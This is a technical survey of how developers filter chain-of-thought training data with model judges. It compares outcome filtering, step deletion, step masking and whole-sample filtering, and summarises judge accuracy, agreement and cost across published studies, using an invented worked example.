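# Filtering chain-of-thought training data with model judges, by step and by whole sample

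## Why reasoning data are filtered, and the three ways to do it

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a large language model writes before it gives a final answer, such as the intermediate sums in an arithmetic problem or the approaches it tries and abandons on a proof. Its main purpose is to improve the model's answers. Developers also use it to train other models. They collect worked solutions from one model, the teacher, and fine-tune another model, the student, on them. Fine-tuning means continuing the student's training on these solutions until it reasons in a similar way. Each training example, or sample, consists of a problem, the teacher's written reasoning (the trace) and a final answer.

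Teacher models make mistakes, digress and repeat themselves, and training a student model on their raw reasoning traces pushes it to do the same. To filter out some of this material before training, a developer can have another language model, the judge, read the traces and mark what is wrong, irrelevant or redundant. The developer can then cut the marked parts, leave them in place without training on them, or discard the samples that contain them.

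### What the student learns from a trace

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, numbers and symbols. Given everything so far, the student assigns a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, θ, to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\;y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

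Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ problems, and $y_{i,1}$ to $y_{i,T_i}$ are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. If the probability is 0.1, it adds 2.30. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote, whether or not it is correct. If the teacher wrote "36 − 5 = 29", learning to write that lowers the student's loss just as well as learning a correct subtraction would.

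The problem appears only after the conditioning bar, so the student reads it but never has to predict it. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) minimise the same loss for software agents, whose traces alternate between the model's actions and the computer's responses. The responses also stay in context without counting towards the loss.

The student has to predict each token in the trace once, and then uses it as context for every later token. Masking a token removes it as a prediction target but leaves it in the context, while deleting it removes it from both.

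### How the final answer became the filter

The simplest check on a trace is whether its final answer is correct. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, write reasoning for thousands of questions. When the model got a question wrong, it tried again with the correct answer as a hint. They fine-tuned the original model on only the traces that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the process with the improved model writing the traces, so each version learned from the previous one's reasoning. STaR reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that the method assumes traces that lead to correct answers are better than traces that do not.

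A year later, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its common name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model wrote 100 candidate solutions for each training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The researchers dropped solutions with a wrong answer or with equations that failed a check by a Python program, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53 correct solutions per problem, of which about five were distinct. Adding the distinct solutions to the original training data raised the model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%.

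Neither of these comparisons includes a student trained on the same traces with the wrong ones left in. They show that model-written reasoning is useful training data, but not how much the filter contributed.

The practice became standard anyway. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the usual form, in which a strong teacher such as GPT-4 writes several responses to each question and the developer discards every response whose answer differs from the reference. Slinko and colleagues describe the same routine as the norm for agents, except that the response must pass a test suite instead of matching an answer. This report uses the term "outcome filtering" for any method that keeps or discards a whole sample based only on its final result.

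### What the final answer misses

Outcome filtering keeps bad reasoning whenever it reaches the correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem with CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question. A blind guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word-similarity tricks reach about 30% with no reasoning at all. Some of the surviving traces were circular: the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, therefore this is the answer. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct traces, they got more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. They left how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings as an open problem.

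Besides guessing, a model can reach a correct answer through other kinds of unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined competition-maths solutions from a small Qwen model whose training had rewarded only correct answers. They identified six kinds of flaw in solutions that had correct answers but unsound reasoning.

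| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Seeing that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and declaring it even for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Muddled working, then the correct x = 1003 from nowhere | 21 |
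| Unproved assumption | Taking a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the case that maximises the area | 18 |
| Error that the question does not depend on | Finding x = −5 in place of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are worse than others. Many teachers would let the unchecked division pass, but none should accept the sixes. The miracle steps are the strangest, and many of them probably happen because the model has memorized the answer and can jump to it when the derivation fails. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely outputs. These included the correct answer for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of problems where the solution had some other flaw.

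How often this matters depends on the teacher. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined GSM8K solutions from older maths models, about fifty of which contained at least one invalid step. These flawed solutions still reached the correct answer 52% of the time when every step was relevant to the problem and followed from the ones before, compared with 24% for the rest. The best count for recent frontier models is in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which studied solutions to very hard physics questions. Of 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a genuine error. In eight of the 24, the model either repaired the error or made it while exploring a side branch, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. Flawed traces do get through, but with a strong teacher most of their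 errors are minor.

Outcome filtering also makes the opposite mistake of discarding the good steps in failed attempts, which may waste more data. Slinko and colleagues use a public set of about 25,000 agent runs on software-repair tasks, of which 61% failed. They checked 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes, even in failed runs. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the figure would have to be far too low to justify discarding every step of a failed run. Outcome filtering loses the most data on difficult problems, where successes are rare. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stalled because problems the model never solved contributed nothing to training, so they added the hinted second attempt.

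### Two small curated sets: s1K and s1K-1.1

One influential dataset was built without the answer check. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, with traces from Google's Gemini, and selected 1,000 samples for quality, difficulty and diversity. Removing failed requests left 54,116, and removing badly formatted items left 51,581. For difficulty, they excluded questions that smaller models could already solve, which left 24,496. They then sampled across subject areas, with a preference for longer traces, to get the final 1,000, called s1K. A second version, s1K-1.1, keeps the same questions but replaces the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

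Muennighoff and colleagues graded the answers afterwards and found that only 53.6% were correct in s1K and 63.0% in s1K-1.1. Both sets are popular baselines for later filtering methods, so these accuracy figures matter when a new filter beats either one. The researchers had used heuristics to choose the questions with some care, but no one had screened the reasoning for errors, so a judge could still find many.

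### One trace, three filters

An invented example makes the operations concrete. The problem: pens cost £3 each, and Maya buys 12 and gets £5 off the total; what does she pay? The teacher writes a trace of five steps. (What counts as a step varies between studies. It can be a paragraph, an attempted approach or one turn of an agent.)

1. Twelve pens at £3 each cost £36.
2. Taking off the discount, 36 − 5 = 29.
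3. Check: 29 + 5 = 34, not 36, so that subtraction was wrong. 36 − 5 = 31.
4. The pens were £3 each and Maya bought 12 of them.
5. So she pays £31.

The final answer is 31. An outcome filter keeps the whole sample, so the student trains on all five steps, including the bad subtraction. Suppose instead that a judge rejects step 2 as wrong and step 4 as redundant.

**Step deletion** cuts the rejected steps out of the text before training. The student then trains on this text: "Twelve pens at £3 each cost £36. Check: 29 + 5 = 34, not 36, so that subtraction was wrong. 36 − 5 = 31. So she pays £31." Removing step 4 does no harm. Removing step 2, however, leaves a check that refers to a missing subtraction and an unexplained 29, so the student learns to write corrections for mistakes that aren't in the text.

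**Step masking** leaves all five steps in the text but drops the loss terms for steps 2 and 4. The student reads "36 − 5 = 29" without being trained to write it, and it still learns to write step 3 after such a line. However, the redundant step remains, so the trace is no shorter.

The table shows what the student has in view when it learns to predict each part, with P for the problem.

| Part | Nothing removed | Step deletion | Step masking |
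|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | P | P | P |
| Step 2 | P, 1 | absent | in view, no loss |
| Step 3 | P, 1, 2 | P, 1 | P, 1, 2 |
| Step 4 | P, 1–3 | absent | in view, no loss |
| Step 5 | P, 1–4 | P, 1, 3 | P, 1–4 |
| Answer | P, 1–5 | P, 1, 3, 5 | P, 1–5 |

**Sample filtering** keeps or drops a whole sample without editing its trace. If every step must pass, this sample is dropped, and the correct multiplication and the useful check are lost along with the error. If only half the steps must pass, the sample is kept because three of its five steps do, and the student trains on everything in the "Nothing removed" column, including step 2 as a target.

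Suppose the teacher had gone straight from step 2 to an answer of 29. Outcome filtering would discard the whole sample, including the correct first step. Deletion or masking could keep that step, provided the developer also dealt with the wrong final answer.

### Judging steps does not mean removing steps

Deletion and masking need a verdict on each step. Sample filtering can manage with a single score for the whole trace, but it can also use step verdicts, and in practice it often does. Do and colleagues built two filters on one judge, which scores each step for relevance and coherence while seeing only the problem and the earlier steps (causal judging). The first filter prunes individual steps from s1K-1.1. The second goes back to the large Gemini pool behind s1K and assembles 1,000 samples in which every step passes. The scoring is the same in both, and only the unit of removal differs.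 (Do and colleagues give the size of that pool as 159K; the count in the s1 paper itself is 59,029.)

Yuan and colleagues had already combined the two levels in a modest way, using a Python program to check the equations in each solution and discarding the whole solution if any equation failed. Slinko and colleagues combine them differently, keeping every step of successful runs, sending only failed runs to a judge, and masking the steps it labels harmful.

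Step verdicts can be combined into a decision about a whole sample, but a single score for a whole trace doesn't identify which step to cut. The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the judge. If a judge passes each step with a 98% probability, independently of the others, and every step must pass, a five-step trace survives about 90% of the time and a hundred-step trace about 13% of the time. This rule skews the training set toward short traces even when the individual steps in long traces are no worse.

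## How a judge scores the steps of a trace

The steps in the pen example were numbered, and its one mistake and one repetition were obvious. Real traces have no numbering and many doubtful cases, so before a judge can filter them, the developer has to decide where each step ends, what makes a step bad, how much of the trace the judge may read, and which scores lead to rejection.

### Dividing the trace

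The simplest way to divide a trace into steps is to cut it at every blank line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divided maths solutions this way, and the method suits short solutions in which each paragraph holds one calculation. Long traces break into far more pieces, and *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that many were too small to contribute anything by themselves. That paper used GPT-4 to group neighbouring pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. Its traces averaged 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, or about 276 tokens per section.

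A developer can also split the trace where the model changes approach, at words such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", so that each unit is one whole attempt. This makes abandoned attempts easy to remove, but the judge has to give a single verdict on everything in the attempt, including any calculation that the trace uses later.

A model can also divide the trace into steps. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) prompts a model to keep repetitions, checks and hesitations as separate steps, and not to merge or judge anything. If the model tidied the trace while dividing it, it would remove the redundancy that the judge is supposed to find. However, the prompt has the model describe each step, and deletion and masking require the exact original words, so the developer would still have to match every description to its text.

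For software agents, a step is usually one turn, which *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines as one action plus the observation the computer returns. Models asked to find the decisive error in a run often miss by one turn, apparently because some of them pick the observation where the error shows up instead of the action that caused it. Even a one-turn miss makes a filter remove the adjacent step and leave the mistake in the training targets.

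### Choosing the criteria

The obvious criterion is correctness, to which Do and colleagues add relevance and coherence. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. Step 4 of the pen trace, which repeats the price and the number of pens, is correct but adds nothing.

Coherence is harder to define. *C2-Faith* (2026) counts a step as coherent only if it is a direct logical consequence of the earlier ones, so a sensible guess or a new approach fails. Do and colleagues use a looser definition. Their annotators sometimes marked every step of a solution as relevant and coherent even though it contained an invalid step. Because their training filter uses only relevance and coherence, an otherwise sensible step with an arithmetic error can pass.

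The developer also needs a rule for correct work built on a mistake. Suppose the pen trace went on to calculate Maya's change from £50 as 50 − 29 = 21. The subtraction is right, but the 29 is wrong. The judging prompt from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking steps in very hard maths, counts any step based on an earlier error as incorrect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints that prompt. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also penalises dependent steps, but only until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. Under that rule, step 3 of the pen trace would get full credit for catching the earlier bad subtraction.

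Fan and colleagues tested their rule by having judges pick the best of eight agent runs on GAIA, a set of research questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode picked a successful run 64.2% of the time with the rule and 50.9% without it. With reasoning off, the same model did slightly worse with the rule, at 49.1% against 52.8%. The scores are all multiples of about 1.9 points, which suggests the test had only 53 questions. The larger gap would then be seven questions and the smaller one two.

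Some judges score importance instead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance by having a model finish the trace many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The importance is the change in how often these continuations reach the trace's own final answer. This might help to find padding, but it doesn't find errors, because a false subtraction that determines the final answer of £29 is one of the most important steps in the trace.

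### Hiding the later steps

Do and colleagues call their method causal stepwise evaluation, or CaSE. For a problem $Q$, the judge's verdict on step $k$ under criterion $a$ is

$$\mathrm{Eval}_{a}\left(\mathrm{Step}_k \mid Q,\ C_{<k}\right),\qquad C_{<k}=\{\mathrm{Step}_1,\dots,\mathrm{Step}_{k-1}\}$$

where $a$ is relevance or coherence. The judge never sees the later steps or the final answer.

Hiding the ending of a trace from the judge is meant to prevent hindsight bias. A judge that has seen the ending may rate the early steps as more coherent than they were, or miss a flaw because the result was correct. Hiding the ending also puts the judge in the same position as the teacher, which wrote each step without seeing the next.

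Later steps can also contain useful evidence. Step 3 of the pen trace contains an explicit statement that step 2 was wrong, which a causal judge doesn't see when assessing step 2. Hiding later steps affects judgments of relevance more than judgments of correctness, because it may be unclear whether a proof needed the result in step 5 until step 30 uses it. Fan and colleagues found that their judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which are neither helpful nor harmful, and suggest that the value of such a step often becomes clear only from what follows. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) hid later steps from judges of agent runs and then showed the complete runs to human reviewers. In one example, a judge had prematurely flagged a reasonable intermediate step of a data-analysis task as an error.

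CaSE produces a yes or no for each criterion, so its scores are easy to turn into labels. Other judges have a middle category, and the developer must decide what to do with it. Slinko and colleagues label steps "good", "harmful" or "unnecessary", then treat the unnecessary steps as good for training. A developer who wanted shorter traces would group them with the harmful steps instead.

### Agreement with human experts

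Do and colleagues tested CaSE on two benchmarks they built, MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH. Each has 100 model-written solutions, half of which contain an error. The solutions and their correctness labels came from earlier datasets based on grade-school and competition maths. Six experts in mathematics education, three per benchmark, marked every step as relevant or not and coherent or not.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels, averaged over relevance, coherence and correctness. The first figure in each cell is for a judge that read the whole solution, and the second is for CaSE.

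| Judge | MRa-GSM8K accuracy | MRa-GSM8K macro-F1 | MRa-MATH accuracy | MRa-MATH macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.776 / 0.863 | 0.480 / 0.612 | 0.698 / 0.868 | 0.442 / 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.760 / 0.849 | 0.606 / 0.660 | 0.759 / 0.815 | 0.649 / 0.669 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.797 / 0.874 | 0.574 / 0.617 | 0.758 / 0.873 | 0.559 / 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.830 / 0.901 | 0.715 / 0.754 | 0.833 / 0.865 | 0.731 / 0.728 |
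| Qwen3-32B | 0.833 / 0.917 | 0.706 / 0.752 | 0.840 / 0.890 | 0.741 / 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.843 / 0.911 | 0.715 / 0.759 | 0.828 / 0.872 | 0.709 / 0.737 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 / 0.915 | 0.746 / 0.766 | 0.843 / 0.877 | 0.732 / 0.742 |

When most steps are good, the same judge can have an accuracy above 0.9 and a macro-F1 around 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are bad, recall is the share of bad steps that the judge flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for bad steps and the F1 for good steps, with equal weight on each.

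Suppose a judge scores 1,000 steps, 900 good and 100 bad, and flags 55 of the bad steps and 45 of the good ones. It is right on 855 + 55 = 910 steps, an accuracy of 0.91. Its F1 is 0.95 on the good steps but only 0.55 on the bad ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.75. A judge that passed every step would still have an accuracy of 0.90, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

For filtering, the 0.55 matters most. If the developer deletes every step this judge flags, almost half of the deleted steps are good, and 45 bad steps stay in the data. The share of bad steps falls from 10% to 5%.

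CaSE doesn't always raise macro-F1. On MRa-MATH, both 32-billion-parameter judges have a slightly higher average macro-F1 when they read the whole solution instead. Many of the largest gains from CaSE are on correctness, which the training filter doesn't use. On relevance and coherence alone, CaSE has the higher macro-F1 in 22 of the 28 comparisons across the seven judges and two benchmarks, the same in one and a lower one in five. With GPT-4o, the gains on these two criteria are all between 0.001 and 0.013.

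Some of CaSE's advantage may come from asking about one step at a time rather than from hiding later steps. Whole-trace judges typically grade all the steps together, and a small model may do better when it has less to do at once. The solutions are also short and come from older maths models, so they are weak evidence of how well CaSE would work on DeepSeek-R1 traces, where the model often takes back what it wrote a page earlier.

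### Judging the steps of agents

Slinko and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet as their judge and checked it against hand labels for 444 steps from 20 runs. They prompted the judge to imagine the shortest correct solution and compare every step with it. A step is good if that solution requires it, harmful if it leads away from that solution, and unnecessary otherwise.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
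|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.660 | 0.835 | 0.737 |
| Unnecessary | 0.253 | 0.221 | 0.236 |
| Harmful | 0.604 | 0.282 | 0.384 |

This judge catches about 28 of every 100 harmful steps. Its precision is 0.604, so for every 28 harmful steps it catches, it also rejects about 18 good ones. Its overall accuracy is 58.6%. The published rates imply that about 254 of the 444 steps were good, so labeling every step good would have been about 57% accurate.

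The definitions may be part of the trouble. Under the prompt, opening an irrelevant file is harmful but redundant exploration is only unnecessary, and two careful people could easily disagree about which one they were looking at. The misses still matter. The judge labelled 7.1% of steps harmful in the 5,000 failed runs used for training. If its precision and recall were the same there as in the hand-labelled sample, about 15% of the steps were actually harmful, and most of those remained training targets.

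Judges have done better in other tests. Fan and colleagues collected human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs, marking each step as helpful, neutral or harmful, and compared 20 models. The best was Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its reasoning mode, which matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. The best open-weight model, Kimi-K2.5 in its reasoning mode, matched it on 75.9%. A separate group of annotators relabelled 100 runs and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the best judge agreed with the labels almost as often as other people did. It was much less accurate, at 65.8%, at finding where a run first went wrong. The judges tended to be lenient, and often labelled neutral steps as helpful.

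Pisupati and colleagues measured how often a judge's flags are justified. Their annotators reviewed 1,131 flags on customer-service and coding agents and accepted 844 of the flagged locations (75%), but only 555 of the explanations (49%). Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from low to high increased the share of its locations that annotators accepted from 59% to 84%. A Qwen3 model did slightly better, at 87%, but it raised far fewer flags, and annotators fully endorsed 148 of them, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS at high effort. The annotators reviewed only what the judges had flagged, so the number of errors that every judge missed is unknown.

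### Trained scorers and sampled continuations

The judges so far are general-purpose models following a prompt. A process reward model, or PRM, is a language model retrained to output a score for each step in place of text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, write the score for step $t$ as

$$p_t=\mathrm{PRM}(Q,x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the steps so far and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is correct. Training uses steps with known labels $y_t$, equal to 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and minimises

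$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

over the $T$ steps. A PRM therefore judges causally by design. It can also score every step in a single pass through the trace.

Having people label each step is expensive, so many developers use sampled continuations instead, a method also called Monte Carlo estimation. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the developer counts how many attempts reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues ran eight continuations per step and got their best results by treating a step as correct if at least one continuation reached the answer.

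This measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step itself is correct. After "36 − 5 = 29", a capable model will often notice the mistake and still arrive at £31, so the false subtraction passes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this as a systematic source of error, because steps that later reflection corrects are rated too highly. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. The method needs known answers and a lot of computing, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out.

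Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions. The PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations scored 40.1, the one trained on labels from a prompted judge scored 46.5, and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as much data. Labels from sampled continuations did best on the easy GSM8K problems and fell behind as the problems got harder.

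They then kept only the solutions on which continuations and the prompted judge placed the error in the same step, about 40% of the data. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on the filtered data, scored 73.5. Qwen2.5-72B, the prompted judge that had helped label the data, scored 61.2 on the same test. A 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored higher than both PRMs, at 87.9.

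Solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning are the most relevant to filtering, because an outcome filter lets them through. On 521 such solutions, the two new PRMs found the error 53.9% and 58.1% of the time, averaged across the four sources of problems. None of the older PRMs reached 40%.

### Long and difficult traces

ProcessBench scores don't carry over to harder material. The 72-billion-parameter PRM that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, whose problems are recent, open-ended and at the limit of what models can solve.

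Long traces are also hard to judge. He et al. built DeltaBench from 1,236 long traces by DeepSeek-R1 and similar models, chosen because they probably contained errors, and had people mark the faulty sections. The best prompted judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had a recall of 57% and a precision of 37%, so most of the sections it flagged were sound. Its F1 on faulty sections, averaged over traces, was 40.8, compared with 29.2 for the best PRM. Prompted judges got clearly worse as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000, while PRMs were about equally poor at all lengths. Judges were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a good reason not to use the teacher model as the judge of its own traces.

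These judges are now old, but a more recent one has its own problem with length. *LUCID* (2026) compared the share of steps that GPT-5-mini rated correct with the true share. For computation steps, GPT-5-mini's figure was 2.5 percentage points too low in the first fifth of a trace and 34.4 points too low in the last fifth. For checking steps, it was 13.7 points too high early on and too low later. A filter using these ratings would delete many sound steps from the ends of long traces. This harshness is the opposite of the leniency that Fan and colleagues found, so developers have to measure a judge's bias on their own data rather than assume its direction.

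Long traces also make it harder to choose a cutoff. He et al. didn't trust PRM thresholds tuned on shorter solutions, so they rejected any section scoring more than one standard deviation below the dataset's average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would reject about 16% of sections however good or bad the traces were.

Scores for whole traces can also be hard to interpret. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) split the Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 traces for the s1K questions into steps at blank lines, scored the steps with Zhang and colleagues' larger PRM, and averaged the scores for each trace. The DeepSeek-R1 traces scored slightly higher, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. *ReasonFlux-PRM* presents this as a weakness of the PRM. However, the two sets differ only modestly in answer accuracy, so some of the overlap may reflect real similarity in quality.

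### Agreement between judges

If two judges reject different steps, the choice of judge affects what the student learns. Judges agree most on whole samples. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 decided which agent runs to keep for training, and GPT-6 Sol then judged 100 of those runs by the same criteria. The two agreed on 91% of them. GLM-5.2 kept 65% of all runs, and two judges that each kept 65% at random would agree on about 55%.

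Naming a single step is harder. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the root cause of each of 1,496 failed agent runs. All three gave the same answer on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346 (23%). Developers who each relied on a different one of these models would therefore often cut different steps. Human reviewers checked only the 384 runs without a majority, so mistakes that the models shared on the other runs may have gone unnoticed.

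Agreement also depends on how loosely a study defines it. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o mini grade traces from 1 to 5. Its grades were within one point of GPT-4o's 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 75% of the time and human annotators' 78% of the time. This measure counts a 3 and a 4 as agreement, but a filter that keeps only traces graded 4 or above would keep one and drop the other. The judge's scores correlated with a PRM's at only 0.15 over all traces, but at 0.78 on the traces that the models had written most confidently. Prompted judges and PRMs are evidently not interchangeable, at least on the uncertain traces, where filtering is most needed.

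### What judging costs

Hiding the later steps makes judging more expensive. Take a trace of 40 steps with 200 tokens each. A judge that reads it once processes 8,000 tokens. A causal judge that handles each step in a separate request reads 200 tokens for the first step, 400 for the second, and so on up to 8,000 for the last:

$$200\,(1+2+\dots+40)=200\times\frac{40\times 41}{2}=164{,}000$$

That is 20.5 times as much text to process, before counting the problem and the instructions. Separate requests for relevance and coherence double it to 328,000. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total, so the longest traces account for most of the processing. Caching removes most of the repetition, because the computer can store its work on the earlier steps and process only the new text each time. A PRM avoids the repetition by scoring all 40 steps in one pass.

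Sampling continuations takes far more compute than either. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the original trace, the model has to generate about 1.25 million tokens to sample eight continuations after every step.

Judges also generate text, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. *RefCritic* (2025) trained two models to critique solutions, and by the end of training their critiques averaged 3,500 and 8,000 tokens. One critique of that length per trace is affordable, but a judge that generated 3,500 tokens about each of 40 steps would produce 140,000 tokens for a single training example.

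Slinko and colleagues paid $660 to label 5,000 agent runs with Claude 4 Sonnet, or about 13 cents per run. Their prompt has the model judge all the steps of a run together. Their hand-labelled runs averaged 22 steps, and at that length, uncached causal judging would have required the model to read roughly twelve times as much text. People are much slower. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators needed about 20 minutes to review the flags on one customer-service run, and at that pace 5,000 runs would take nearly 1,700 hours.

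## Deleting steps from a trace

Once a judge has rejected a step, the simplest fix is to delete it. This keeps every problem and most of the teacher's text in the training set, and the student isn't trained to write the bad step. But the teacher had the rejected step in its context when it wrote the later ones, so they may depend on it, as the check in the pen example depends on the false subtraction. A deletion method therefore has to decide both whether a step is bad and whether the rest of the trace still makes sense without it. Published methods differ most on the second decision.

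### Testing whether later text needs the step

Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SLIM*, handle the two decisions separately. They collected 59,759 hard maths problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and split each trace at phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Another method", so that each part contained one approach. The traces averaged about 12 parts. After reading dozens of them, the researchers identified five common faults and wrote a criterion for detecting each. The judge, an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B, applied all five criteria to every part.

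| Criterion | What the part has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Apply the method it proposes | Remarking that the problem resembles three-dimensional matching, then moving on |
| Effectiveness | Simplify or advance the problem, or show the limits of a method | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 120 without looking for a pattern |
| Coherence | Derive each intermediate result by calculation or proof | Settling on a minimum of 2/√5 because a proper check would take too long |
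| Preliminary conclusion | Reach a finding, or a verdict on the approach, before the next part starts | Planning to list the three-digit numbers that meet two conditions, then switching approach |
| Valid verification | Avoid repeating an earlier check by the same method | Finding twice that 2⁷ − 7² = 79 is not divisible by 9 |

A part fails if it misses any of the five criteria, and 50.16% of the parts failed. The failure rate on each criterion could be much lower. If parts missed each one 13% of the time, independently, about half would still miss at least one. The 50.16% figure is also not an error rate, because no criterion directly tests whether the mathematics is right. Yao and colleagues report no human check of the judge's verdicts.

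Half of the parts failed, so dropping every sample that contained a failed part would have left very little data. Yao and colleagues instead had QwQ-32B check whether later text used any variable, expression, conclusion or verification from each failed part. They kept the failed parts that later text used and deleted the others.

Their example of a flawed part that has to stay comes from a geometry problem about a triangle PAB. In the first part, the model gives a formula for the triangle's area from the coordinates of its corners, suggests that a cross product might work better, and stops without trying either method, so the part fails on effort. In the second part, the model tries half the base times the height. In the third, it returns to the coordinate formula and substitutes the numbers. Deleting the first part would remove the formula's first appearance. The third part repeats the formula,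 so this trace might still have made sense without the first, but the test favors keeping text.

The dependence test requires reading the later steps, which a causal judge cannot see. A developer could still hide those steps while the judge decides whether a part is bad, and reveal them only when the judge decides whether to delete it.

Many of the rejected parts probably stayed. The final training set, which the researchers also sampled to favour clean traces, averaged 8.7 parts per trace, only 30% fewer than before. A student trained on all of the edited traces averaged 59.6% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 58.1% for one trained on the originals.

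### Measuring how much a step matters

A developer can also test a step's importance by removing it and seeing whether the correct answer becomes harder to predict. *LIMOPro* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version perplexity-based importance refinement, or PIR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first splits the trace into steps of a few sentences. It then sorts them into four types, with help from a list of telltale phrases: forward reasoning, verification, trying a second method and correcting an error. Four postgraduates reviewed 5% of the labels, and all four agreed with 93.4% of those they reviewed. PIR never cuts forward reasoning.

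For each remaining step, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then measures how well the trace predicts the correct answer with the step and without it:

$$\mathrm{PIR}(s_i)=\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(R\setminus s_i)}{\mathrm{PPL}(R)}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\log p(a_j\mid R,a_{<j})-\log p(a_j\mid R\setminus s_i,a_{<j})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the whole trace, $R\setminus s_i$ is the trace without step $i$, and $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the tokens of the answer. PPL is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. If the answer is one token and removing a step lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the step scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. A negative score means the model predicts the answer better without the step. PIR deletes the lowest-scoring steps of each type, up to a proportion the developer chooses.

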